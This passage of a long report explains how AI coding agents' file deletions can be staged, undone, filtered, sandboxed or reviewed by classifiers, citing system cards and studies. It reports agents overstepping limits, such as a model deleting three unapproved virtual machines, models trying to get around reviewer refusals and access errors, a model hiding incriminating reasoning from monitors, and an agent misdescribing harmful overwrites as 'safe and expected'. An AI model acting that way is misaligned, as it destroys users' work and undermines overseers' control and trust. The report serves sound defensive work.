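Rollback gets little attention in research on agents more generally. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviews 435 works related to agents that carry information from one session to the next. Most of the research concerns storing and retrieving that information, and the survey calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the information's lifecycle. The survey covers memories, permissions and task lists more than users' files, and the researchers describe their collection as scoped rather than complete. It therefore can't show how many coding products offer undo, but it suggests that product developers have little published work on recovery to draw on.

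Users of Codex, Cursor or any other agent can test which deleted files their version restores. In a disposable folder, they can create a committed file, an untracked file and an ignored file, ask the agent to delete all three with `rm`, and then try the product's undo feature. Repeating the test after the agent has edited another file is also useful, because the product may take snapshots only when the agent edits a file.

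## Staging deletions until the user commits them

Git and checkpoints can bring a file back after the agent has deleted it. With staging, the agent works on a view of the file system that behaves like the real one, so it never reaches the real file. When it runs `rm about.html`, the file disappears from the view but stays on the disk. At the end of the session, the user either commits the changes, which applies them to the real files, or aborts, which discards them.

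Staging works no matter how a program deletes a file. `rm`, a Python script and a compiled build tool all go through the same view, so the harness doesn't have to predict which files a command will affect. The need to predict this was the weak point of copying files beforehand.

### Union file systems

Overlay file systems, also called union file systems, can stage an agent's changes. With OverlayFS, the Linux version described earlier, Ana's real files form the lower tree, and the agent's writes go to the upper tree. According to Brown's documentation, OverlayFS records the deletion of a lower file by putting a "whiteout" with the same name in the upper tree, usually a special device file with the number 0/0. The combined view hides both the whiteout and the file beneath it. OverlayFS can also mark a directory in the upper tree as opaque, which hides everything in the lower directory of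 the same name.

Ana can discard the agent's work by deleting the upper tree. Keeping the work is harder because OverlayFS has no commit operation, as Wang and Zheng point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026). A separate program has to go through the upper tree, copy the changed files down, and delete the real file that each whiteout marks as deleted.

Renaming a file in the lower tree is slow because OverlayFS copies the whole file to the upper tree under its new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one. If the agent renames a 4-gigabyte video, this takes eight seconds at 500 megabytes per second, even though the contents haven't changed. By default, renaming a lower directory fails with `EXDEV`, so `mv` copies everything in it. The `redirect_dir` option avoids this copying for directories but not for files.

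The upper tree also mixes the effects of all the agent's commands, so to undo only the latest command, a harness would have to freeze the upper tree after every command and stack a new tree on top. Each layer can slow down file lookups. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, OverlayFS failed at about 50 layers because the list of layers was too long for the mount command.

### How YoloFS stages a deletion

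YoloFS, the file system built by Zhong and colleagues, runs in the Linux kernel on top of an ordinary file system such as ext4. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their root directory, so it covers the whole disk, not just the project.

Its main idea is to store file contents separately from paths, using three structures:

- The flat file store is an ordinary directory that holds the contents of new and changed files under plain numbers.
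- The override tree, which the kernel keeps in memory, lists the paths that differ from the real file system. Each one leads to a numbered file in the store, to another location among the real files, or to nothing.
- The session journal is a file to which the kernel adds a record whenever the override tree changes. The records are S (stage a file), D (delete) and R (rename).

When the agent deletes `about.html`, YoloFS marks the path as absent in the override tree and adds a D record to the journal, without copying any data. The real file keeps its inode and birth time, so after an abort Ana still has the original file, whereas `git restore` would have created a new one.

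YoloFS also renames files without copying them. It makes the new path lead to the file's existing location and marks the old path as absent. It copies a real file in full only when a program opens it for writing, and skips the copy if the program empties the file first.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with six system calls on a directory `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

| Call | Journal record | What the agent then finds |
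|---|---|---|
| Open `a/x` and empty it | S: `a/x` is now stored file 1 | `a/x` is empty |
| Write to `a/x` | None | `a/x` has new contents |
| Delete `a/y` | D: `a/y` | `a/y` is gone |
| Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | R: `a/x` to `a/y` | The new contents are in `a/y`, and `a/x` is gone |
| Create the directory `c` | S: `c` is now stored file 2 | `c` is empty |
| Rename `a` to `c/b` | R: `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` contains `y` and `z` |

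The real directory `a` still holds the original three files. A command-line program replays the journal and shows the user the net result, in which `a` has become `c/b`, `x` is deleted and `y` is modified.

The net result is correct, but a user who reads that `y` was modified might expect a small edit. In fact, the agent deleted `y` and put a rewritten `x` in its place, so a commit would destroy the old contents of both files. A review screen should therefore show how much of the old text is left, or list the replacement as a deletion.

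Scratch files that the agent creates and deletes in the same session need no review, because the final view matches the real file system at those paths. The creation-only rule therefore holds for these files without a separate provenance record.

### Going back one command

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. The marker also starts a new generation of stored files. If the agent writes to a stored file from an earlier generation, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate file and keeps the old one. The kernel holds only the current override tree, so ordinary file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

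After each command, the agent receives a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The journal records what each path pointed to before a change, so the command-line program can produce the list from the journal's latest entries alone.

If the list shows unexpected damage, the agent can "travel" to an earlier snapshot. For example, if it runs a build and then a code checker that deletes two source files, it can travel to the snapshot taken after the build. The program replays the journal up to that snapshot's marker, rebuilds the override tree and installs it in the kernel, and the two files reappear in the view. Travelling adds a marker to the journal and removes nothing, so Ana can still inspect the abandoned state, and the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake. But a ZFS rollback discards everything after the snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong.

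Snapshots also cover damage to a project's Git history. As YoloFS's *Design and implementation* explains, YoloFS treats Git commands as ordinary file operations, so it stages the effects of `git reset --hard`, `git clean` or a deleted `.git` folder like any other change.

### Commit and abort

Only the user can commit or abort staged deletions. The kernel checks the calling process's root directory and refuses to let processes inside the agent's view commit deletions or change access rules. If an agent could commit its own deletions, staging would protect the user's files little more than letting the agent run `rm` directly.

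Aborting clears the override tree, the file store and the journal. To commit, the command-line program goes through the final tree, moves the stored files into place, applies the agent's renames to the real files, and deletes the real file at each path marked absent. If the agent swapped two names, the program first moves the files to temporary paths so that neither overwrites the other.

The deletions in a commit are permanent. A harness could add a second chance by moving the deleted files into quarantine at this point.

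### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would use snapshots to correct themselves. They wrote 11 small projects and in each one asked the agent to do a routine task, such as running a formatter or installing dependencies. The command for the task also destroyed files. In three projects, the agent could see this by reading a single script. In three more, a Makefile (a file of build instructions) called a second script, and in two the damage was at the end of a longer chain. The last three used compiled programs without source code.

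The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS. They also ran Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini CLI with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. These models date from around the start of 2026. With YoloFS, the agent received the usual list of file changes after each command but no instruction to look for damage.

Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and restored an earlier state in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one of these, a compiled code checker deleted two files, which the agent called "unusual for a linting tool". The agent accepted the damage in the other three tasks, but the changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected them.

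Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user first. Copilot also let the damage happen in 10 and asked in one. Gemini CLI let it happen in nine and couldn't run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user in all 11, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command. Its questions showed the command but not the files at risk, so the researchers did not count them as preventing the damage.

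The three accepted cases are the most useful for judging the method. A deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal deployment. An installer replaced `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults, and a repair tool reset two settings files. Each change could have been part of the task, and a list of changed files can't show whether the user wanted them.

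These results show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would work in practice. Zhong and colleagues kept the projects small, at 10 to 41 lines of code, to give every agent a fair chance of finding the trap in advance, but this also made the list of changes short. A missing source folder is much easier to spot among five entries than among 5,000. The team tested YoloFS only with Claude Code and reported one outcome per task. No human users took part, so the three "user-correctable" cases don't show that a user would have corrected the mistakes.

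### 112 routine tasks

The second test measured how often agents interrupt the user. Each of its 112 tasks required one file operation, such as copying or deleting a file, on a path that was inside the project, outside it or reached through a symlink. A test program ran each agent in a simulated terminal and answered its permission prompts, choosing "don't ask again" whenever that was an option. The program then compared the resulting files with the expected ones.

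| Set-up | Success | Tool calls per task | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.9 | 2.2 |

YoloFS reduced user interactions mostly for work inside the project. It needed no user interactions there because it could stage every change, while plain Claude Code averaged 0.8. Outside the project, YoloFS averaged 0.9 and Claude Code averaged 1.1. Codex needed as few interactions as YoloFS because it allowed writes inside its sandbox, but those writes changed the real files immediately.

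The figure of 0.4 leaves out the final review, when the YoloFS user commits the changes, because Zhong and colleagues counted only the questions an agent needed answered before it could continue. If Ana reviewed each of these tiny tasks separately, the total would be 1.4, more than for plain Claude Code. Staging saves her attention in long sessions, where one review replaces dozens of questions.

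### Other ways to stage changes

BranchFS, by Wang and Zheng, gives an agent several copies of a workspace, called branches, so that it can try different solutions at once. Each branch stores its changes in its own directory, where a "tombstone" file records a deletion. A commit applies the deletions to the parent workspace first and then copies in the modified files. Once one branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others.

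The Python library that accompanies BranchFS commits a branch automatically when its task succeeds, for instance when the tests pass, so no person has to approve the commit. Tests rarely depend on Ana's notes or photographs, so a branch that deleted them could pass every test and be committed.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype with a simpler rule and the same problem. The prototype copies the workspace before a risky command, restores it if the command fails, and discards the copy if the command succeeds. An `rm -rf` with the wrong path normally succeeds, so unless the prototype's blocklist stops the command, the prototype discards the copy when Ana needs it.

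AgentFS, from the database company Turso, keeps the agent's changes in a database file. Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* gives the example of an agent that runs `rm README.md`. AgentFS adds the file to a table of whiteouts, or deletion markers, and leaves the real `README.md` in place. It stages only changes to the working directory. Most of the disk is read-only to the agent, but a few folders, such as `~/.local` and `~/.npm`, are directly writable, so deleting a file there removes the real file.

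AgentFS also logs the agent's tool calls with their times and results, and users can search the log with database queries, according to Turso's *Audit Filesystem Changes*. AgentFS leaves the commit to the user. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* suggests applying accepted changes "manually or via script" and deleting the database file to discard the rest. In another Turso guide, the agent pushes its finished work to a Git branch. This is fairly safe for deletions because Git transfers only changes to tracked files, so deleting an untracked file in the overlay doesn't delete the original.

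*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) clones the project folder at the start of a session and lets the agent work in the clone. At commit, it compares the agent's version of each changed file with the version now in the project folder and with a copy from the start of the session. It merges edits to different lines. If the user and the agent changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it cancels the whole commit and reports the conflict.

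Zhao reports 94% fewer prompts in 50 scripted tasks, but this follows almost directly from the design. Each task had 30 tool calls and one commit, so asking only at the commit gives 50 prompts in 1,500 calls. The user can also approve all commits for an hour, which raises the reduction above 99%, but then 49 of the 50 commits reach the real files unreviewed.

| Design | How it records a deletion | Who or what commits | If Ana edits the real files meanwhile |
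|---|---|---|---|
| OverlayFS | Whiteout in the upper tree | A separate program | Behaviour undefined |
| YoloFS | Absent path and a journal record | The user | No merge described |
| BranchFS | Tombstone file | A command, or the library on success | Parent workspace is read-only |
| AgentFS | Whiteout in a database | The user, a script or Git | No merge described |
| Aegis OS | File missing from the clone | The program, after approval | Merges, or cancels on conflict |

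### What staging costs

Zhong and colleagues compared three of these systems with plain ext4 by reading and writing a staged 1-gigabyte file in small pieces. "Cached" means the data was already in memory.

| Operation | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read, cached | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read, cached | 0% | −19% | −93% |
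| Random write | −1% | −12% | −84% |

Another test repeated a programmer's work on the Linux kernel, starting with a new Git worktree and continuing with builds, searches, edits and Git commits. YoloFS took as long as ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then hit a bug that stopped the test.

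Wang and Zheng's own figures for BranchFS look much better. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the workspace had 100 files or 10,000, and committing a megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. They measured reads at 19% of normal speed, or 82% with a shortcut for unmodified files. Zhong and colleagues tested a modified file, to which the shortcut doesn't apply, and used smaller requests. Wang and Zheng argue that these speeds are enough because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. Their argument is reasonable for an agent that edits a few source files, but not for one that builds a large program.

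BranchFS is slow mainly because it uses FUSE, a Linux interface for running a file system as an ordinary program. Each request has to go from the kernel to that program and back, but the user needs no administrator rights or new kernel code.

Cloning a project is quick on a file system that can share data between copies. Zhao cloned 1,000 files in 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac and 15.6 milliseconds on Btrfs. Yan's prototype makes full copies instead, which added 1.8 seconds per command for a 250-megabyte project. Yan's paper reports this as a 14.5% overhead, but the increase in its timings, from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, is 39%.

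*DeltaBox* (2026) saves the state of running programs together with their files, for agents that keep data in memory as well as in files. It extends OverlayFS to switch layers without unmounting anything, so returning to an earlier state is fast. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine, so it suits servers better than personal laptops.

### Changes the user makes meanwhile

With staging, the time between checking a file and deleting it grows from microseconds to hours. Suppose the agent stages the deletion of `about.html` at 10:20, Ana rewrites the real file at 11:00, and she commits the session at 12:00. If the commit deletes whatever is at that path, she loses the new version.

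YoloFS's journal identifies a real file by its path, and Zhong and colleagues describe no check that the file at that path is unchanged since the agent staged its deletion. A harness could add this check by recording each file's details when it stages the deletion and comparing them at commit. Zhong and colleagues also leave merging work from several sessions to other systems.

BranchFS avoids the problem by making the parent workspace read-only while branches exist. This suits a server where only agents work, but Ana couldn't save her edits in the workspace until the agent had finished. OverlayFS is the least suitable for files that someone is using because, according to Brown, its behaviour is undefined if the lower tree changes while the overlay is mounted.

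### Effects that staging can't hold back

An abort restores files but can't take back a message to another computer. As Yan notes, a file-system snapshot can't "un-send" a web request. Even inside a staged view, `terraform destroy` makes the cloud provider delete the real servers, and `git push` sends real commits. A database server that runs outside the view will also delete a real table when the agent asks it to. Wang and Zheng suggest holding such requests until the user commits the staged changes, but they haven't built this. Holding a request would be difficult when the agent needs the answer before it can continue.

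Staging doesn't protect secrets such as passwords, because aborting a session can't undo a read. YoloFS therefore pauses a program that tries to read a protected path, which by default means anything in the home directory, and asks the user for permission. It denies the read if nobody answers in time.

BranchFS also doesn't protect files outside the branch from changes made through symlinks with absolute paths, as Wang and Zheng acknowledge. If a project contains a link to `/home/ana/photos`, deleting a picture through that link could delete the real one. YoloFS avoids this because its view covers the whole disk.

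Like quarantine, a staged deletion frees no space. An agent clearing a full disk could delete 20 gigabytes, find the free space unchanged and go on to delete more. The harness should report how much space a commit would free.

### Reviews that nobody reads

After the kernel work described above, a full review would have listed more than 100,000 files, nearly all of them build output or source files from the new worktree. If the agent had also deleted one page of notes, few people would have noticed that deletion in the list. The review should start with deletions and replacements of files that existed before the session, and summarize the new files from a worktree or a build in a single line. If the program allowed partial commits, Ana could also commit the harmless changes and leave a doubtful deletion staged.

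The agent's summary is a poor substitute for reading the list. In the installer test, the agent described the overwritten settings as "safe and expected", and a user who relied on that description would have committed the harmful changes.

### The need for a kernel module

YoloFS supports Linux 6.8 and 7.0, the default kernels of two recent Ubuntu releases. Installing it requires administrator rights, and because it runs in the kernel, a bug in it can crash the whole machine. It doesn't run on macOS or Windows, where many of the losses described earlier happened. AgentFS runs on macOS, where it presents its view of the files as a network drive and so needs no kernel extension.

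## Who decides whether a deletion runs

Few people use a staging file system, so on most computers an agent's `rm` deletes the real files immediately. Something has to decide beforehand whether the command may run. A developer can put a rule such as "don't delete files that existed before the session" in five places, which differ in what information is available and in how they usually fail.

| Where the rule is | Information available | Usual failure |
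|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions and training | The conversation and the files the model has read | The model ignores, loses or misapplies the rule |
| A filter on command text | The command before it runs | The effect differs from what the text suggests |
| A second model that reviews actions | The command and part of the conversation | It lacks a relevant fact or misjudges the command |
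| The user's approval | The prompt, and the user's knowledge of their own files | The user approves without reading |
| The operating system | The program, the path and the operation | It can't distinguish wanted from unwanted deletions in a folder the agent may change |

### Instructions and training

The model has the user's request and has usually read some of the files, so it has more information about the purpose of a deletion than a filter does. But it can ignore or lose an instruction, as described earlier. Training is meant to make the model careful even when nobody has told it to be.

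OpenAI noticed that its Codex models attempted destructive actions more often when they came across edits the user had made during the task. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company therefore trained that model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex program for the model to ask the user about such conflicts.

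OpenAI tests a model by placing a user's changes and data in the way of a task and checking whether it overwrites them. The April scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the July scores from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Avoidance, April | Avoidance, July | Avoidance and a correct result, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | – |
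| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

thezvi points out in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that 88% avoidance still leaves 12%. The test is deliberately hard, so this doesn't mean the model destroys data in 12% of ordinary tasks. The avoidance score also favours inaction, because an agent that gives up at the first conflict overwrites nothing. The last column corrects for this by counting only the tasks in which the agent did the work correctly and overwrote nothing. Even the best models managed this in fewer than half of the tasks.

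OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. This change may have caused Sol's slightly lower score.

Another OpenAI test, closer to a clean-up, requires the model to undo its own changes after a long session while keeping the simulated user's work. GPT-5.3-Codex reverted its changes perfectly in only 1% of cases and scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work, despite its 0.88 for avoidance. GPT-5.5 did much better, at 52% and 0.57, but that is still poor for a task people often give to agents. A model that is good at leaving files alone can still be bad at remembering which ones it made, and the provenance record would supply that information.

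OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test, which used workplace applications such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. When the models also received a policy listing the actions that need the user's confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for both. These figures can't be compared with the avoidance scores, and they provide little evidence about shell commands. OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

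In one case from OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, but the model couldn't find them where it looked. It chose three others without asking, killed their running processes and force-removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost. A simple check outside the model, comparing the approved names with the actual targets, would have stopped this.

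### Filters on command text

A filter compares a command with a list of patterns before the shell runs it. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same command. But it checks only the command's text, and the same text can delete different files depending on the value of a variable, the contents of a script or a link in the folder. A filter strict enough to catch most harmful deletions would also block a lot of routine work.

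Filters are most useful for targets that almost nobody wants to delete. Claude Code has one for `rm` and `rmdir`. According to Anthropic, its "critical paths" include the top of the file system and the folders directly below it, the home directory, the working directory and its parents, and the top of each Windows drive. Users can write allow rules that let chosen commands run without a prompt, but these rules don't apply to removals that the filter flags as critical.

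How Claude Code handles a recognised removal depends on the permission mode. In auto mode, and in the mode that bypasses nearly all permission checks, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and tells Claude what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further critical removals immediately until the user sends a new message. Denying by default suits a session left running overnight.

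The check also interprets some shell syntax. It flags `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` because the variable may be empty. Claude can rewrite this as `rm -rf "${DIR:?}"/*`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty. The check covers the quoting mistake that emptied `$1` in the Mythic Society case, and Anthropic's documentation gives an almost identical command as an example. It would also easily catch the stray `~/` from December 2025.

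Ana's photographs count as a critical path only if they are in one of the listed places. Anthropic also warns that the check can miss commands and doesn't replace an operating-system limit. Any rule that approves shell commands can let a missed command run. In the bypass mode, users can turn off the prompt altogether.

Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode is riskier than its name suggests because it approves `rm`, `rmdir`, `mv` and several other commands without asking, as well as file edits, on paths inside the working directory. If Ana keeps ten years of notes in that folder, the agent can delete a file with `rm notes-2016.txt` without prompting her. Removing the whole folder still triggers the critical-path check.

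Anthropic recommends this mode to people who would rather review changes afterwards, for example with `git diff`. But `git diff` doesn't show the deletion of an untracked file, and Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover `rm`. If Git wasn't tracking the old notes, Ana would have nothing to review and no copy to restore.

### The user's approval

Usually only the user knows which of the files that existed before the session matter, and a confirmation prompt gives them a chance to object. But too often the prompt shows only a command, and the user has to work out which files it would delete.

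According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most of the commands are probably harmless and ought to run, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They may reject plans more often because plans come up less often and are easier to read than shell commands, but they may also prefer another approach.

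Users' settings are better evidence that prompts wear people down. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Five percent of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Some of those probably ran in containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, so the figure overstates how many people work without protection.

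### Review by a second model

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can use the request as well as the command, so it can allow `rm -rf dist` after the user says "rebuild the site" and block the same command after the user says "don't touch dist". Anthropic made the mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and later extended it to other plans.

Claude Code's classifier blocks commands such as `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd` by default, on the presumption that they would discard uncommitted work. A user's approval normally lifts a block for one action only. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier returns no decision, Claude Code denies the action.

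Anthropic compared the classifier with people in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%.

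The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the decisions overlapped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more dangerous ones, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They might catch a larger share if they saw fewer prompts, since they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

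Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers' own files weren't at risk, so Ana would probably look harder than they did at a command that threatened her photographs. The 89% detection rate is for "dangerous" commands in general, and Anthropic gives no separate rate for deletions. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in this study, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

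The company also had a model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Deleting rows from a production database would count as serious harm. Users chose their own modes, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

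Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment, such as the state of the Git repository. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so these rates don't measure how often the classifier misses in ordinary use.

A classifier can fail because it lacks information, as with the missing tool results described earlier. It can also lose the user's instructions. If Ana says "don't delete anything in drafts", the classifier treats this as a reason to block, but the limit no longer applies if the harness later removes her message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that must always apply. False alarms can also cause harm, as the Mythic Society case showed.

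OpenAI also monitors its models' written reasoning, which Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which made destructive behaviour easier to detect. But OpenAI later found GPT-6 Astra less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so a deletion safeguard shouldn't depend on the model writing down its plans.

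Denying a deletion should also stop the agent from trying to delete the files another way. In Codex, a reviewer called Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI tested how models behave after Auto-review refuses an action. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an access error, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its other safeguards. Still, the harness should apply the same decision to any later attempt to delete the same files.

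### Limits set by the operating system

The operating system receives the actual request to delete a file, after the shell has expanded the command. Its limits therefore apply whichever program deletes the file, and they don't depend on anyone understanding the command.

When Codex runs on a personal computer, its sandbox restricts file edits to the current workspace by default, according to OpenAI. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS, seccomp and Landlock on Linux, and a separate system on Windows. In the cloud, Codex runs in a container on OpenAI's servers and can't reach the user's own disk.

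This kind of sandbox would prevent many of the worst losses, which reached beyond the project folder. It offers much less protection inside that folder, because the agent needs permission to change files there. An accidental `rm -rf ~` could still empty a project in the home directory. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can delete the working directory.

Landlock can block a process from deleting files while still letting it write to them. A harness could use this to block direct deletions in the project and offer its own delete tool, which would check the provenance record. Compilers and package managers delete temporary files as they run, so they would need a separate folder where deletion is allowed. The agent could still destroy a file by overwriting it.

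Some legitimate commands don't work inside a sandbox, so coding agents provide ways to run them outside it. Codex users can approve a command to run with full access. Claude Code by default allows a sandboxed command to run again outside the sandbox, and an existing allow rule or the bypass mode can approve the retry without a prompt. Its strict sandbox mode turns these retries off. Sandbox protection is often absent when users need it, as it was when home directories were deleted in Codex.

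### Grading actions by how far they can be undone

All five kinds of gate need a rule for choosing which actions to stop. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes grading each tool call by whether its effects are reversible. The last column below applies the paper's general classes to deletion.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act | Listing the files that a deletion would remove |
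| R1, restorable | The earlier state can be restored exactly | Act, then notify the user | Deleting a private file after saving a complete copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Deleting installed packages that can be downloaded again |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Deleting a database that only the provider's staff can restore |
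| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make good the effect | Never act without explicit permission | Deleting the only copy of a photograph |

Exact restoration has three conditions:

1. The complete earlier state must be on record, for example in a saved copy or a version history.
2. The person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

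PocketOS's data survived, but the company needed Railway to restore it, so the deletion failed the second condition. If an agent deletes a page from Ana's live website, she may be able to restore the file within minutes, but under a strict reading, the deletion fails the third condition as soon as a visitor finds the page missing.

The same `rm` can be R1 or R4, depending on the preparations made before it runs. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, the harness must confirm that it has saved the old state before an action can count as R1. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. Their classifier only checks for this confirmation, and another part of the system has to make the copy.

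#### Why existing labels are not enough

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool's developer attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes and compared the results with their registry of 536 tools. Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118 (24.5%) had a different class in the registry.

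The hints gave a stricter class than the registry in 85 cases and a more lenient one in 33. Some disagreement was unavoidable because no combination of hints translates to R2. For 61 tools, the difference would have changed whether the harness asked the user before running the tool. For 20 of these, the hints would have let the tool run without asking, although the registry required the harness to ask.

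The 118 cases are disagreements with the registry, which may itself be wrong in some of them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry, 67 were a higher class and six were a lower one. AI had proposed most of his ratings and he approved those in batches, so the review isn't an independent standard. The classes are useful for stating what an undo needs to achieve, but the published labels aren't reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding whether a deletion runs.

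#### Restores that destroyed newer work

The recovery experiments give firmer results because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's rating. Waghmare and Sufi applied an agent's edit to a text file, sometimes let a second writer edit it too, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. They used four versions of the file with different character sets and line endings.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
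|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| A later edit in another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Stopped and kept the current file | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| A later edit on the same line | Erased the later edit | Stopped and kept the current file | Stopped and kept the current file |

All four versions gave the same results. The snapshot restored the original file every time, so a test that compared only the restored file with the original would have counted recoveries that lost edits as successful. An undo feature also has to check what changed after the action it is reversing.

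A similar loss occurred in SQLite, a database stored in a file. An agent created a table and another writer added a row to it. Undoing the agent's change dropped the table, which returned the database to its original state but also deleted the other writer's row.

The registry's R1 label for commits had an exception in Git. The suggested undo is a soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit and leaves the files as they are. This worked in the ordinary case. When the agent had committed during an unfinished merge, the reset restored the branch, the index and the files, but not Git's record of the merge. The next commit would therefore be an ordinary one, without a link to the branch being merged.

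The soft reset also removed the wrong commit when a contributor had committed after the agent. It took the contributor's commit off the branch and kept the agent's, although the contributor's file stayed on the disk. Checking that the newest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. The later edits always finished before the undo began, and the experiments didn't cover simultaneous writes or crashes. The researchers conclude that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

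### Fewer prompts or stricter gates

Developers disagree about how often an agent should ask for approval. Frequent prompts tire people, who then approve everything or switch the protection off. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. The opposite worry is that people who expect to be able to undo a deletion will stop checking what the agent deletes.

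The evidence for prompt fatigue is fairly strong, although much of it comes from a company whose product replaces prompts. But fatigue is only part of the problem, since testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through even early in a session. Prompts therefore need to be easier to judge as well as less frequent. "Delete 203 files older than this session, including `lecture-notes.docx`" gives Ana something to recognise, unlike a long `find` command.

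None of these studies measured whether reversible defaults make people careless. They plausibly do, and the danger would be greatest where undo restores less than users believe, as with Claude Code's checkpoints. If the harness has a complete copy and can restore it without overwriting later work, a careless deletion mostly wastes time.

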